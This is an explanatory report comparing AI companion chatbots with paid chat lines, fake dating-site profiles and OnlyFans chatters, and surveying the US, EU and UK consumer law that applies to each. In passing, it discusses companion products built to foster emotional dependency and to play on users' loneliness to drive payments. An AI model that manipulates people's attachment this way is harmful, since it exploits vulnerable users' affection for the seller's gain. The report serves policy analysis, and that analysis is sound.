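# Paid chat lines, fake dating profiles and the regulation of AI companions

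## The three older trades, the new products and the law that applies to them

AI companions are chatbots that companies design or market for an ongoing personal, romantic or sexual relationship with the user. They belong to a line of business that began in the early 1980s, when phone companies started to let outside firms charge callers for what they heard. Dating sites, webcam sites and paid-messaging sites came later. Firms in each of these trades have sold synthetic intimacy, meaning closeness that a script, a hired stand-in or a machine produces for money.

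Lawmakers and courts have dealt with the older trades for about forty years. They have tried price announcements, spending limits, refunds, age checks and action against sites that invented their members, and several of these ideas now appear again in proposals for AI companions. But the old rules were meant to protect customers who did not know what a call cost or whom they were talking to, whereas companies mostly sell AI companions openly as software.

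### The older trades

A premium-rate service is content or conversation charged to the phone bill at more than the price of a normal call. It earns money for both the phone company and the provider. Some of these services are reputable, such as the charity donations by text and votes on TV talent shows that Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, lists in its *Statement* (2024) on future regulation of the field. In the United States, most premium-rate services used numbers beginning with 900. Congress found in the *Telephone Disclosure and Dispute Resolution Act* (1992) that they had become a billion-dollar national industry within a few years. A chat line is a premium-rate number on which callers talk to one another or to paid staff. British Telecom's Talkabout, which joined strangers in group calls in the 1980s, was an early example.

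Some dating sites made their money from fake profiles, which the site's owner created or commissioned. A man joins for free, receives a flirtatious message and finds that he has to pay to reply. Software sends some of these messages, and others come from operators, people the site pays to write as invented characters. JDI Dating, an English company that the US Federal Trade Commission pursued in 2014, used such profiles to sell subscriptions.

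Webcam and paid-message sites sell access to a real performer, either live by the minute or through messages that the customer pays to open. But the customer may be writing to someone else, because some creators on the subscription site OnlyFans have paid workers, called chatters, answer fans in the creator's name.

### The new product

AI companions differ from ordinary chatbots mainly in purpose. *The spread of AI companions and the challenges they generate* (2026), written by Mar Negreiro and Öykü Dilara Anaç for the European Parliament's research service, describes them as chatbots for personalised, emotionally engaging interaction, with Replika and Character.AI the best known. *Risks and Rights in Artificial Companionship* (2026), which the European consumer organisation BEUC produced with a law clinic at Sciences Po in Paris, lists four features: the companion remembers what the user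 has told it; it mirrors the user's mood; it has a name, a face or a voice; and it is available at any hour, sometimes writing first. When a tester asked Replika to be their girlfriend, the reply began "I'd love that" and went on to speak of a connection between the two of them.

User numbers are large but imprecise. According to figures cited by BEUC, about 40 million people worldwide have used Replika at some point, and about 20 million use Character.AI each month. Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026) found that 27% of American adults who use the internet have social interactions with AI systems. That survey included people who confide in general assistants such as ChatGPT, so its figure covers much more than the use of companion products.

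| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 1980 | AT&T runs a national phone poll on a 900 number after a US presidential debate |
| 1992 | Congress passes its law on pay-per-call services |
| 1995 | Match.com opens, one of the first dating websites |
| 1996 | Congress passes Section 230, on liability for what others post online |
| Late 1990s | Webcam sites begin to sell live video and chat |
| 2005 | The EU adopts its directive on unfair commercial practices |
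| 2016 | OnlyFans opens |
| 2017 | The company Luka releases Replika |
| 2022 | Character.AI opens to the public |
| 2025 | New UK rules on unfair commercial practices take effect |
| 2026 | The European Commission proposes the KIDS Act and the Digital Fairness Act |

### Three wrongs

People who complain about these businesses often use the word "exploitation" for at least three different wrongs, and a remedy for one may do nothing to fix the others.

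Hiding the price is the simplest deception, since nobody has to feign love. Congress observed in 1992 that a caller usually owes the money as soon as the call is over, so an advertisement that omits the charge harms the caller before any bill arrives. A textbook from the course publisher Lumen Learning describes a case about newspaper advertisements that offered jobs and gave a 900 number to call. The advertisements did not mention that each call cost $15, and in 1990 a federal court held that the omission was deceptive.

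Lying about who is speaking is a separate matter from hiding the price. A dating site customer may know exactly what each message costs and still be defrauded, because the woman he is writing to does not exist.

Another practice is using attachment to sell. The customer knows the price and who, or what, is on the other end, but the seller plays on affection, loneliness or the fear of losing the relationship to get the next payment. The seller does not have to lie, which makes this the hardest of the three to write a rule against.

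Axios' *AI companions are filling the human connection gaps* (2026) quotes Kay, a Replika user who calls an AI character named Jack her husband, as saying, "We're lonely, not stupid." She already knows Jack is a machine, so a notice saying so would tell her nothing new. She believes most people who choose AI for companionship are like her, but gives no figures. BEUC is less sure that this knowledge protects users. It says a user may know the AI is pretending and still be so caught up in the pretence that she struggles to resist its influence.

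The same trade can involve more than one of these wrongs. A chat line could conceal its charges and also pass off paid staff as ordinary callers, and a chatter on a subscription site may both lie about their identity and exploit a fan's devotion.

### Deception and unfairness in US law

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans "unfair or deceptive" practices in commerce. The two words carry separate tests.

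The FTC (2016) restated its long-standing rule that a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably in the circumstances and if it is material, meaning that it would probably affect what they do or decide. The FTC's 1983 policy statement on deception covers omissions as well as false claims. This test applies readily to hidden prices and invented people, but much less readily to a seller who has told the customer the truth.

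The FTC can find a practice unfair even if nobody lied. It set out the modern test in a 1980 letter to two senators. The injury to consumers must be substantial, the benefits of the practice must not outweigh it, and consumers must have had no reasonable way to avoid it. Most cases involve financial harm, though unwarranted risks to health and safety can also qualify. Emotional harm ordinarily does not, except perhaps in an extreme case where tangible injury can also be shown. The FTC added that it had never relied on immorality alone and would not do so in future, so a complaint based only on distaste for the sale of affection would not succeed.

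The difficult part for AI companions is avoidability. In its 1980 letter, the FTC wrote that it acts when a seller creates or takes advantage of an obstacle to free choice, not to second-guess purchases. Its examples include promoters of fake cures who exert undue influence over cancer patients. A footnote adds the Arthur Murray dance studios, where teams of salesmen put emotional pressure on customers and refused to let them leave the room until they signed. A companion company can argue that its subscribers may cancel whenever they like. A critic can answer that when a company builds a product to produce attachment, the attachment is the obstacle. The letter offers some support to both sides, but probably more to the company, because the FTC said it would apply the idea of undue influence only to conduct close to coercion that caused significant injury.

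There is also little case law on unfairness from the years when phone lines flourished. According to an FTC account of the doctrine, the agency overreached with it in the 1970s and then almost entirely avoided it in the 1990s, even though Congress had written the test into statute in 1994.

### The European and British rules

The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, by contrast, bans misleading practices and aggressive practices as separate categories. Aggressive practices use harassment, coercion or undue influence, according to EU Monitor's summary. The United Kingdom kept this scheme after leaving the EU and re-enacted it, with changes, in rules that apply to conduct from 6 April 2025.

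The British government's guidance, *Unfair commercial practices* (2025), defines undue influence as exploiting a position of power to put pressure on consumers in a way that significantly limits their ability to make an informed decision. That power may come from the customer's vulnerability, including temporary vulnerability caused by events such as bereavement or divorce, if the trader could reasonably have foreseen it. In one example, funeral staff press a bereaved relative to buy a more expensive coffin to spare the family "shame". Such pressure is closer to selling through attachment than anything in the FTC's letter, and it does not require confining the customer. The same rules ban 32 practices outright, including falsely presenting oneself as a consumer. That ban would seem to cover a dating-site employee who poses as another lonely member.

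The EU's AI Act prohibits systems that exploit vulnerability due to age, disability or a social or economic situation. BEUC argues that this list excludes loneliness and grief. If so, general consumer law protects lonely adults better than the AI Act does.

Two proposals could change EU law. The European Commission put forward the KIDS Act on 17 September 2026. According to Nik Roeingh's *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?* (2026), it would require providers of companions that minors can use to avoid designs "likely to create emotional dependencies". The Digital Fairness Act followed on 11 November. It would replace the directive with a regulation that applies directly in every member state, and would ban deceptive design on any trader's website or app, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). Existing EU law has a similar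 ban on dark patterns, designs that steer users into choices against their own interest, but it covers only online platforms, so it may well not apply to a company that sells its own chatbot and hosts nobody else's content.

Neither proposal is law yet. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) leaves open whether the Act would protect consumers well when AI agents are involved. The four legal scholars read the Act on the day of its release.

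### Section 230

Under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, an American online service does not count as the publisher or speaker of information that somebody else provides. European websites lack a defence in this form. *This 1996 Law Protects Free Speech Online* (Reason, 2026) gives the example of a user who defames someone on Facebook, where the user is responsible and Meta is not. A provider can still be liable for information it has developed itself, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Section 230* (2024). A dating site therefore has a strong defence when a swindler posts a false profile, but a weak one when its own staff wrote the profile.

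The company's own model generates an AI companion's replies, so they seem closer to the staff-written profile. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote Section 230, have said that it does not cover generative AI. The case is less clear for services such as Character.AI, where users write a character's description and the model generates its lines.

So far the question has mattered less than people expected. Quinn Emanuel's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026), a law firm's survey of the cases, found that people who sue over chatbots mostly attack the product's design rather than treat the company as a publisher. In 2025 a federal court in Florida declined to dismiss claims of this kind in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, which a mother brought after her 14-year-old son's suicide. The court did not decide whether the claims were right.

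### The regulators

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) polices selling and advertising in most industries, while the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) regulates phone companies. The FTC Act normally bars the FTC from regulating companies that carry calls for the public. For pay-per-call services, Congress therefore put the phone companies' duties in the FCC's statute and also gave the FTC authority over those companies under the FTC's new pay-per-call rules. In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies, including Character Technologies, Meta and OpenAI, to explain how they test companion chatbots for harm to children and how they make money from users' engagement. It issued the orders under a power to conduct studies, so they are not accusations of lawbreaking.

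The British names changed more often. Oftel regulated telecommunications from 1984 until Ofcom replaced it at the end of 2003. A separate body supervised premium-rate services from 1986, first as ICSTIS (the Independent Committee for the Supervision of Standards of Telephone Information Services), then from 2007 as PhonepayPlus and from 2016 as the Phone-paid Services Authority. Ofcom took over its work on 1 February 2025. The Competition and Markets Authority enforces the general rules on unfair commercial practices. In the EU, national authorities do most of this enforcement, though the Digital Fairness Act would let the Commission investigate some large cross-border cases itself and fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover.

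### When a remedy carries over

A remedy from the older trades is worth applying to AI companions only if the harm it cured is present in the new product and regulators still have the lever it used, meaning their way of putting pressure on the seller. For chat lines, the lever was often an intermediary that carried the service or the payment between seller and customer. The provider could not collect its money without the phone company.

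The price message shows how one of the two conditions can be met without the other. In 1992 Congress told the FTC to require pay-per-call providers to state the cost at the start of each call and let the caller hang up then without paying. An AI companion that shows a flat monthly fee on its payment screen does little of the harm this rule addressed, but one that sells credits in the middle of an emotional conversation may do much more. The rule currently covers neither product, because companion companies charge through cards and app stores rather than 900 numbers. The FTC has the power to extend the definition of pay-per-call to similar services that provide "audio information or audio entertainment". That wording might cover a companion that talks, but it is hard to see how it could cover one that only types.

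## Charging by the minute: how paid phone lines made money and ran up bills

Paid phone lines spread in the 1980s partly because phone companies could collect small sums from thousands of strangers. Callers gave no card number and signed nothing, and the charge appeared later on the household's phone bill. This made the lines easy to use on impulse. It also meant that callers often ran up charges someone else had to pay.

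### From the call to the seller's account

In 1990, AT&T asked the US Federal Election Commission whether political campaigns could raise money through 900 numbers. In *Advisory Opinion Request*, its lawyer Nemeroff (1990) described the several companies involved in each call. The seller advertised a number and a price, per call or per minute. A service bureau usually answered the calls, because few sellers had enough traffic to justify buying the equipment or training operators. AT&T carried the call. The caller's local phone company added the charge to the caller's phone bill, bought the debt from AT&T and collected it. AT&T then took out its fees and sent the rest to the service bureau, typically within about two months.

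AT&T charged a billing fee, usually 10% of what callers paid, and a transport fee for carrying the call. The Florida Public Service Commission's *Order Approving Tariff Filing* (1991) gives the transport fee as 30 cents for the first minute and 25 cents for each additional minute. An AT&T price list kept by DiscMaster (1996), an archive of old computer discs, lists the same fees, plus $1,200 to set up the service and $1,000 a month for up to 960 lines.

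Suppose a seller charged $2 a minute and a caller stayed on the line for an hour. This example uses AT&T's fees and an assumed price.

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Caller's charge: 60 minutes at $2 | $120.00 |
| AT&T's billing fee: 10% | $12.00 |
| AT&T's transport fee: 30 cents, then 59 minutes at 25 cents | $15.05 |
| Left for the service bureau and the seller | $92.95 |

After AT&T's fees, each minute beyond the first brought in $1.55. At that rate, just under 11 hours of calls covered the monthly line charge, although the seller still had to pay for advertising and any live staff. One caller who stayed for an hour earned the seller slightly more than 60 callers who hung up after a minute, and the seller had to attract only one person instead of 60.

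Unpaid bills affected the seller differently depending on whether the caller complained. According to Nemeroff, AT&T could remove a charge that a caller disputed. The service bureau then lost the income and still owed the transport fee, $15.05 in this example. If the caller did not pay but raised no dispute, AT&T treated the sum as a bad debt, which its 10% fee was meant to cover, and paid the service bureau anyway. Under that contract, a seller had good reason to worry about complaints but rather little to worry about whether a caller could afford the call.

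British sellers used a similar system. Terry Lewis, a Labour MP who campaigned against the lines, told the House of Commons that anyone could get a licence to run one for £100 and that calls cost 38p a minute (Hansard, 1987). British Telecom (BT) negotiated its share privately with each provider, and Lewis complained that its interest was purely financial. His 1989 motion, *British Telecom And Sale Of Callstream Services*, concerned a newspaper's allegation that a BT sales executive had encouraged a customer to set up a sex line and had called "filth" one of the biggest parts of the market. Thirty-three MPs signed the motion.

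### Talkabout

BT ran Talkabout itself, so it carried the calls, sold the service and collected the bills. It launched the service in Bristol in 1983 and later extended it to other parts of the country. Callers dialled into a conversation of up to ten people. BT offered one line for adults and another for under-18s, but had no reliable way to keep either group off the other's line. In a debate recorded in Hansard (1988), John Butcher, a junior trade minister, said the price was between 11p and 41p for three minutes, depending on the time of day.

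In the first half of 1986, the government and the telecommunications regulator, Oftel, received complaints, mostly about teenagers who had run up large bills without their parents' knowledge. One household that normally paid £50 a quarter got a bill for over £600. People also complained about obscene language, girls who gave out their addresses and arranged blind dates, and drug trafficking.

BT agreed to new safeguards that year. It assigned one monitor to every two teenage conversations, with instructions to stop callers from swearing, making dates or giving out names and addresses. It played a recording of the price before connecting each caller and cut callers off after 10 minutes.

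Complaints fell for a time, then surged again in late 1987. Geoffrey Dickens, a Conservative MP, told the Commons about a family in his constituency who normally paid £35 to £45 a quarter for their phone and now owed more than £1,000. Their 16-year-old son had played truant since Christmas, spent his days on Talkabout and destroyed the bills and reminders. Dickens had heard of another quarterly bill of more than £2,000.

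BT's 10-minute limit on each call did not prevent such bills, presumably because callers could just dial again. By a rough calculation, £1,000 paid for about 122 hours of talk at the highest price Butcher gave, or more than 700 calls of 10 minutes each. At the 38p a minute that Lewis quoted for premium services, it paid for about 44 hours, or more than 260 calls.

One weakness of the price recording was that BT played it to the teenager making the call, not to the parent paying the bill. Lewis showed the Commons a bill for £351, nine-tenths of which came from calls to Talkabout by the customer's 15-year-old son. He said a 15-year-old girl in Scotland had attempted suicide after her mother received a bill for £397, and was now recovering. Some parents took their telephones to work, but their children bought £5 handsets and plugged those in instead, he said (Hansard, 1988). Young people had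 also written to him saying they were addicted to the service and, if so, hearing the price again was unlikely to help them much.

The monitors' job was almost impossible, because one person might have to follow 20 callers in two conversations and could step in only after somebody had sworn or given out a phone number. Lewis said that teenagers had also invented a code for swapping numbers. When Oftel's staff rang the teenage line early in 1988, they heard a good deal of foul language, and callers arranged dates despite the monitors.

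Bryan Carsberg, the head of Oftel, considered the controls inadequate but hesitated to abolish the service. People had told him that Talkabout was particularly valuable to lonely and isolated callers and could greatly benefit disabled people. He had a legal duty to promote the interests of all telephone users, and Butcher warned that a court might find a ban arbitrary if Carsberg had not gathered evidence about them. Oftel therefore commissioned an opinion survey, and Carsberg said he would give particular weight to parents and people who paid the bills. Butcher also mentioned milder remedies. BT could connect calls only with the bill payer's agreement or list Talkabout charges separately on the bill.

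Carsberg faced a real difficulty, because the people who gain most from a service like Talkabout may well be among its heaviest users, and a strict limit on hours would affect them first. Regulators who want to limit the use of AI companions are likely to face the same problem.

BT soon suspended Talkabout, and MPs credited Oftel. But Lewis warned, in an exchange recorded in Hansard, that private chat lines were still operating under government licence. In 1989 the Monopolies and Mergers Commission reported that about 120 companies were running some 11,000 premium-rate lines, figures that a minister repeated in Hansard (1989). The Commission recommended a compensation scheme for chat lines and, according to Hansard (1991), letting customers bar premium-rate calls from their phones. Carsberg introduced separate codes of practice for group chat lines and one-to-one services in December 1989.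 By July 1990 he had decided to withdraw his recognition of the one-to-one code, and those services would have to stop on 1 August unless he recognised a new one (Hansard, 1990).

### The American lines

The early American services mostly sold short recordings. A contributor to TELECOM Digest, a discussion list about telephones, recalled in *900 Service and AT&T* that most of AT&T's 900 lines cost 50 cents a call around 1980. AT&T paid the companies that made the recordings only 2 to 5 cents a call, according to Christianity Today's *AT&T Acts to End Phone-Sex Services*. Local phone companies ran similar services on numbers beginning with 976. Pacific Bell, which started one in August 1983, let the seller set the price and collected it from the caller, according to a court opinion carried by Leagle.

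Recorded sexual messages, known as "dial-a-porn", became a large part of the business. In New York, callers made 6 to 7 million such calls a month in the six months to April 1985, or 15 to 18% of all calls on the local network for recorded services. For each call, the providers received 2 cents and New York Telephone received 9.4 cents, according to a federal appeals court opinion on Justia. That gave the phone company roughly $600,000 a month before costs, compared with about $130,000 for all the providers combined.

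At 2 cents a call, a provider needed an enormous number of callers. Providers changed their messages several times a day, as other lines did with weather reports and sports results, and a single number could receive up to 50,000 calls an hour, according to Judge Oakes, who heard a case about one of the companies. Providers also needed impulse calls. When an appeals court upheld a law requiring customers to request access in writing, experts told the Los Angeles Times' *OTHER NEWS* (1991) that losing these calls could destroy the trade.

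AT&T at one point decided to stop paying the companies behind its 900 numbers, to drive phone sex off its lines. But by 1990 it was marketing a service that let sellers keep most of the money. On a line charging $2 a minute, AT&T took less than a quarter of the caller's payment, whereas New York Telephone had taken more than four-fifths on its lines. Per-minute pricing also gave sellers a reason to keep callers on the phone, since they could earn $1.55 for each extra minute instead of a flat 2 cents a call.

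Starting a paid phone line did not take much capital. Time's *Who Ever Said Talk Was Cheap?* describes a former advertising executive who put $35,000 into a line that listed job openings. Two years later he had 30 services and expected $10 million in revenue that year. Teleline, a service bureau, advertised that it would set up a client's 900 number at no upfront cost and might finance the advertising. It said its own programmes already produced tens of millions of minutes of calls a year.

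When Congress legislated in 1992, it treated pay-per-call as a mostly useful industry with some dishonest members. It found that many of the businesses offered valuable information, and that those that misled customers also harmed their reputable competitors. It also found that individual states could not deal with the problem because the calls crossed state lines, and that the lack of uniform national rules had confused callers, sellers and regulators. Congress wanted accurate advertising, parental consent for callers under 18 and adequate rights of redress. It made no finding about loneliness, or about callers who knew the price and could not stop calling.

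The Bush administration shared the concerns but opposed the bill because the two federal regulators had already acted. The FCC had adopted rules that required a price message and let households block pay-per-call numbers once for free, according to the White House's *Statement of Administration Policy* (1992). Congress passed the law anyway, and the FTC's 900-Number Rule followed in 1993.

### Keeping the caller talking

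On live lines the seller needed staff who could make a conversation last. *The Fantasy Factory* draws on Flowers's own work as a phone-sex operator and on interviews with other women in the job. The operators took names such as Tiffany and Corvette and helped callers act out their fantasies. Some of those fantasies bored, disgusted or frightened the women, so staying in character was part of the skill. Callers had chosen to pay for a fantasy, but Flowers found that the boundary between deception and belief kept shifting during the calls, which makes it hard to class the trade as either honest fiction or fraud.

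Employers could measure this skill by the length of calls. At one company described in Phoenix New Times' *Lust Cause*, operators had to log the length of every call, and the company calculated their averages. Former employees alleged that it routinely rounded the averages down. Company policy also required operators to hang up on underage callers, but each of these calls reportedly counted as zero minutes and could cost the operator money. For an operator with nine 10-minute calls, one such hang-up would lower the average to nine minutes, making her look worse than an operator who ignored the policy.

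Other companies paid operators a share of the price. One operator, whom Chatelaine calls Emma, usually charges $2.99 a minute, of which the company takes 65%. She earns about $1,500 in an average month, for roughly 24 hours of paid conversation. She called the arrangement "a racket" but told the magazine she preferred it because the company brought in the clients and helped her stay anonymous. Her account is more recent than the others and comes from one worker.

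Mark S. King, who owned a phone-fantasy company for gay men in Los Angeles in the 1980s, charged a flat fee instead of billing by the minute. In *My Phone Sex Career During the Dawn of AIDS*, King (2014) recalls that customers rang a toll-free number and paid $40 by credit card, and that a man called them back once the charge had gone through. Customers knew the full cost before the conversation started, and the company had no obvious reason to prolong the call, although it would still have wanted them to ring again.

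### Toll-free and international numbers

Some sellers were moving callers from one kind of line to another well before Congress acted. In 1987 Lewis, an MP, described a British advertisement for part-time work that gave an ordinary phone number. The person who answered transferred job-seekers to a 38p-a-minute competition line, which got round the industry's code of practice. In *International Audio Text, Director General Of Telecommunications And British Telecom* (1990), Lewis warned that British chat lines would be able to operate through Telecom Australia at 81p or 101p a minute.

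American sellers had a stronger reason to move away from 900 numbers after 1993, because the new protections applied mainly to those numbers. Complaints about 900 numbers fell sharply. But in 1996 the National Consumers League received three times as many complaints about 800 numbers as about 900 numbers, according to the FTC's *Pay-per-Call Rule* (1998).

Callers generally understood 800 numbers to be free, and Congress had banned their use for pay-per-call services. The FTC's rule still allowed charges if the customer had agreed beforehand to pay. Customers could agree orally during the call to the 800 number itself, so dishonest sellers could claim an agreement that was never made. Customers had no way to block toll-free numbers from their phones.

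International numbers gave sellers a simpler way around the rules. Under the 1992 definition, a pay-per-call service had to use a 900 number or another designated prefix, and it had to cost more than the phone call itself. A seller who used a foreign number avoided both conditions. The caller paid only the international rate, and the foreign phone company passed part of it to the seller. Because the charge for the entertainment was hidden in the price of the call, customers had no right to a price message and could not use the special procedure for disputing charges.

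In *FTC v. Daniel Lubell*, the FTC alleged that the defendants lured people into expensive calls to Guyana and the Caribbean with a supposedly free holiday sweepstake and free travel tips. The defendants said they did not charge for the information, but according to the FTC they received part of the foreign phone company's income.

In *FTC v. Audiotex Connection*, the FTC alleged that the defendants distributed a computer program that disconnected the user's modem from the local internet provider and dialed a number in Moldova on its own. The FTC said users did not know they would be billed for the call, or that they had to switch off the computer to end it.

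The industry and its critics disagreed about why sellers had left 900 numbers. Some companies blamed high transport fees from AT&T and its competitors, and said that too many callers were getting their charges cancelled. They argued that other numbers let them offer the same services for less. Sellers did have trouble collecting their money. *Bad Debt Rising in Personals Business*, from the alternative newspaper trade association AAN, described bad debt on 900-number personal ads as having reached "alarming levels". Consumer groups and law enforcement agencies replied that the other numbers were cheaper because sellers could collect unauthorised charges with less fear of having to return them. Both accounts could be true, since the right to dispute a charge protected deceived callers and also helped people who did not want to pay.

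Congress responded in the Telecommunications Act of 1996, which gave the FTC the power to extend the pay-per-call rules to similar audio services, even those that used no 900 number and added nothing to the price of the call. The FTC said that schemes like those in the Lubell and Audiotex cases had prompted the change, although it did not bring the Audiotex case until February 1997. It could already sue over such schemes under Section 5, and did so in both cases. But under Section 5 it could seek only injunctions and money for the victims, while under the 900-Number Rule it could also seek a civil penalty of up to $11,000 for a breach.

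The amendment did not itself extend the rule. In October 1998 the FTC proposed to cover every paid audio service, whatever number the customer dialled, and to stop sellers from hiding their price inside an ordinary call charge. The FCC was still consulting on toll-free and international information services in July 2004, when it issued its *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking and Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2004).

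## Invented people: dating profiles run by software and by paid operators

Dating websites had less need than phone lines to hide their prices, because visitors could join for free and see the subscription price before paying. Some sites instead lied to visitors about who the other members were.

A dating site that is free to join has many members who have not paid, and a message from an invented local admirer gives them a reason to subscribe. The site gets its money as soon as a member subscribes and may go on charging every month even if the admirer never writes again, whereas a phone line that billed by the minute had to keep its callers talking.

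### JDI Dating

In October 2014 the FTC brought its first case against an online dating service. The defendants were JDI Dating and William Mark Thomas, who ran 18 sites, including cupidswand.com and flirtcrowd.com, according to the FTC (2014). Free members could set up a profile and look at other people's, but had to pay to send a personal message, see a picture at full size or read certain messages.

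Soon after joining, members were told by email that an "interested single" in their area had sent them a "wink". The sender was often a "Virtual Cupid", JDI's name for the people it had made up. An FTC blog post gives the example of HeidiHi from Arlington Heights, whose profile described her as a "curvy", "easygoing" woman who loved sporting events and spending time with her family. JDI's software wrote to members at set intervals after they joined, according to the complaint, as excerpted in Truth in Advertising's *Feds Settle with Dating Websites over ‘Virtual Cupids’*.

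JDI marked the fake profiles with a tiny "v" inside a larger "C", but only the terms and conditions explained the logo. On flirtcrowd.com, the terms described the profiles as part of an effort to promote "fuller participation". ABA Journal's *'Virtual cupids' duped dating website members, FTC suit says; company settles*, citing the complaint, reported that many free members could not see the logo until they had paid. Members therefore often saw the warning only after a fake message had persuaded them to pay.

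Memberships cost $10 to $30 a month and usually ran for one to 12 months. They then renewed automatically, which the FTC treated as a separate violation.

JDI settled without admitting the allegations and agreed to pay $616,165 in redress. The *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Equitable Relief* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois, 2014) barred the company from falsely claiming that messages came from "the actual people depicted". JDI also had to disclose clearly, before anyone enrolled, that some messages would come from computer-generated profiles. Online, this notice had to be unavoidable, and JDI could not contradict it elsewhere. Other terms covered renewals, refunds and cancellations, and JDI had to write to existing customers within seven days if it wanted to keep charging them.

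The order allowed JDI to keep its Virtual Cupids if it disclosed them properly, as Truth in Advertising noted, although the ABA Journal reported that the company had agreed to stop using fake profiles. A site that made the disclosure would have been selling something rather like an AI companion, mixed in with real members. Customers would have learned from the required notice that some messages were artificial, but not whether a message from a particular profile, such as HeidiHi, was one of them.

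### Software and paid operators

JDI's notice covered only computer-generated profiles. If a site paid operators to write as invented women, the same notice would not describe those profiles, because a person would be writing every message. The ban on misrepresentation would still apply, because the operator would not be the person in the photograph.

The main difference for the customer is that an operator can read a reply and answer it, while JDI's software sent messages on a schedule. But a site has to pay operators for the time they spend answering, so it presumably has more reason to charge by the message than to sell unlimited conversation for a flat fee. A language model removes much of this trade-off because it can respond to what the customer has just written at very little cost.

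US law does not seem to distinguish much between profiles run by software and those run by paid operators, since a man who pays to write to a local woman has been misled either way. The same issue arises with OnlyFans chatters, who answer subscribers while posing as the creator, although the person in the photograph exists.

### Ashley Madison

Ashley Madison, a Canadian site for married people seeking affairs, had a shortage of women. Between 2002 and 2016, Americans created about 15.8 million male profiles and 3.2 million female ones, according to the FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction and Other Equitable Relief* (2016). Even so, the site welcomed each new male member with a message that "thousands of women" in his city were looking for an affair.

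Ashley Madison's staff filled part of the shortfall with what the company called "engager profiles". The site had 28,417 of them in 2014, and all but three were female. Staff built them from the photographs and personal details of members who had not used their accounts for at least a year, so the women pictured could be real, but they were not sending the messages. The site had no logo to warn customers about these profiles, and the FTC alleged that customers had no way of telling an engager from a genuine member.

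The engagers were few compared with the 3.2 million female profiles that Americans had created over the years. But each one could presumably approach a great many men, because the company automated their replies and also had them send winks and stock messages.

Ashley Madison sent its engagers' messages to members who had no credits in their accounts, whereas JDI sent winks to paying and free members alike. Men without credits could receive a wink for free but had to pay to send a message or start a live chat. The company would have had little reason to single out people who had not paid if it had only wanted to make the site livelier. The FTC alleged that many of these men bought full memberships to write to women who did not exist.

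The practice was publicly known by 2013. In *OnlyFans Defeats “Chatter Scam” Claim*, the law professor Goldman recalls testing students that year on Ashley Madison's use of automated messages to get customers to pay for a reply. The company stopped using engagers in August 2014, but the FTC did not sue until December 2016, after hackers had published the details of more than 36 million users. Of the FTC's five counts, one concerned the invented women, three concerned data security and one concerned the deletion of profiles, so it seems likely that the breach prompted the case more than the engagers did.

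Under the settlement, the court imposed a judgment of $8.75 million, but the company had to pay the FTC only $828,500 of it, provided it had described its finances truthfully. It paid the same amount to 13 states and the District of Columbia. The total of about $1.66 million was small next to the site's estimated US revenue of $47.4 million in 2015. It was also less than the $2.4 million Americans had paid for "Full Delete", a $19 option that was supposed to erase their data but often took months to do so.

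### Match Group and the outside fraudsters

Match.com also charged members to read and answer messages from potential partners. In 2019 the FTC sued its owner, Match Group. The fake admirers in this case were outside fraudsters who had opened their own accounts, and the FTC did not accuse the company of inventing any of them. Many were running romance scams, in which the scammer poses as a suitor, wins the victim's trust and then asks for money.

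When somebody wrote to a free member, Match automatically sent that member an advertisement. One version began "He just emailed you!" and asked, "Could he be the one?" According to the FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Relief* (2019), as many as 25 to 30% of the people who joined each day did so to carry out scams. The advertisements did not mention this, or that in some months between 2013 and 2016, accounts Match itself had identified as fraudulent started more than half of the instant-message conversations.

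Match had a system for catching suspicious accounts, but it protected paying members better than free ones. When Match suspected someone of fraud, it held back that person's emails to subscribers until it had finished checking the sender, but delivered emails to free accounts at once. Each email to a free account could then trigger an advertisement for a subscription.

The FTC had good figures because Match had tracked how many people subscribed soon after being contacted. Between June 2016 and May 2018, about 2.25 million free members received about 4 million messages that Match would have held back from subscribers. More than 250,000 of them subscribed within 24 hours of getting such an email. Counting other kinds of contact, such as "likes", Match found that customers bought 499,691 subscriptions within a day of seeing an advertisement for a fraudulent message. Some of them might have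 subscribed anyway, so the figures do not prove that the messages caused every sale.

A new subscriber could read the scammer's message if Match was still checking the sender, but if Match had already deleted the account, the subscriber learned only that the profile was "unavailable". Some people complained that they had paid for nothing. Match replied that the other member might have temporarily hidden the profile, and assured them that it did not send misleading notices of romantic interest.

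### What Section 230 did to the case

In March 2022 Judge Ed Kinkeade dismissed both claims about the fraudsters' messages and barred the FTC from bringing them again. Goldman's *Quick Links from the Past Year, Part 7 (Section 230)* quotes the main parts of the ruling. The FTC had attacked Match's advertisements, but the judge held that the harmful material was the user's message that triggered each one. He considered the advertisements neutral tools because any member's message would trigger one. In his view, the FTC's actual complaint was that Match had failed to screen out fraudsters or warn people about them, and those were publisher's decisions protected by Section 230.

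The FTC had relied on an earlier case, *Anthony v. Yahoo*, about a dating service that kept showing the profiles of people who had left. Kinkeade saw no similarity, because the FTC had not alleged that Match "created or manufactured" the fraudulent accounts. He also held that a separate part of Section 230, which covers good-faith efforts to screen content, protected Match's decision to check messages to subscribers first.

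Goldman called this a "surprisingly bad loss" for the FTC, and the reasoning is open to challenge. Although fraudsters wrote the messages, Match itself wrote the words "You caught his eye" and sent them even when it suspected that a message came from a swindler. Other courts have since been stricter about a company's own statements. Goldman notes that in 2024 an Ohio appeals court refused to let Match Group use Section 230 to defend its marketing claims. In December 2025 a federal court in California held that Section 230 did not protect OnlyFans' own promises of authentic relationships, though it did protect the site for carrying other people's messages.

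The FTC had wanted $844 million for subscribers, according to Global Dating Insights, a trade publication, but Judge Kinkeade ruled that a recent Supreme Court decision prevented the agency from recovering it. So even if the claims about the fraudsters had survived, the FTC would have had trouble using them to repay customers. It could still pursue Match over other practices and seek civil penalties under a law on automatically renewing subscriptions.

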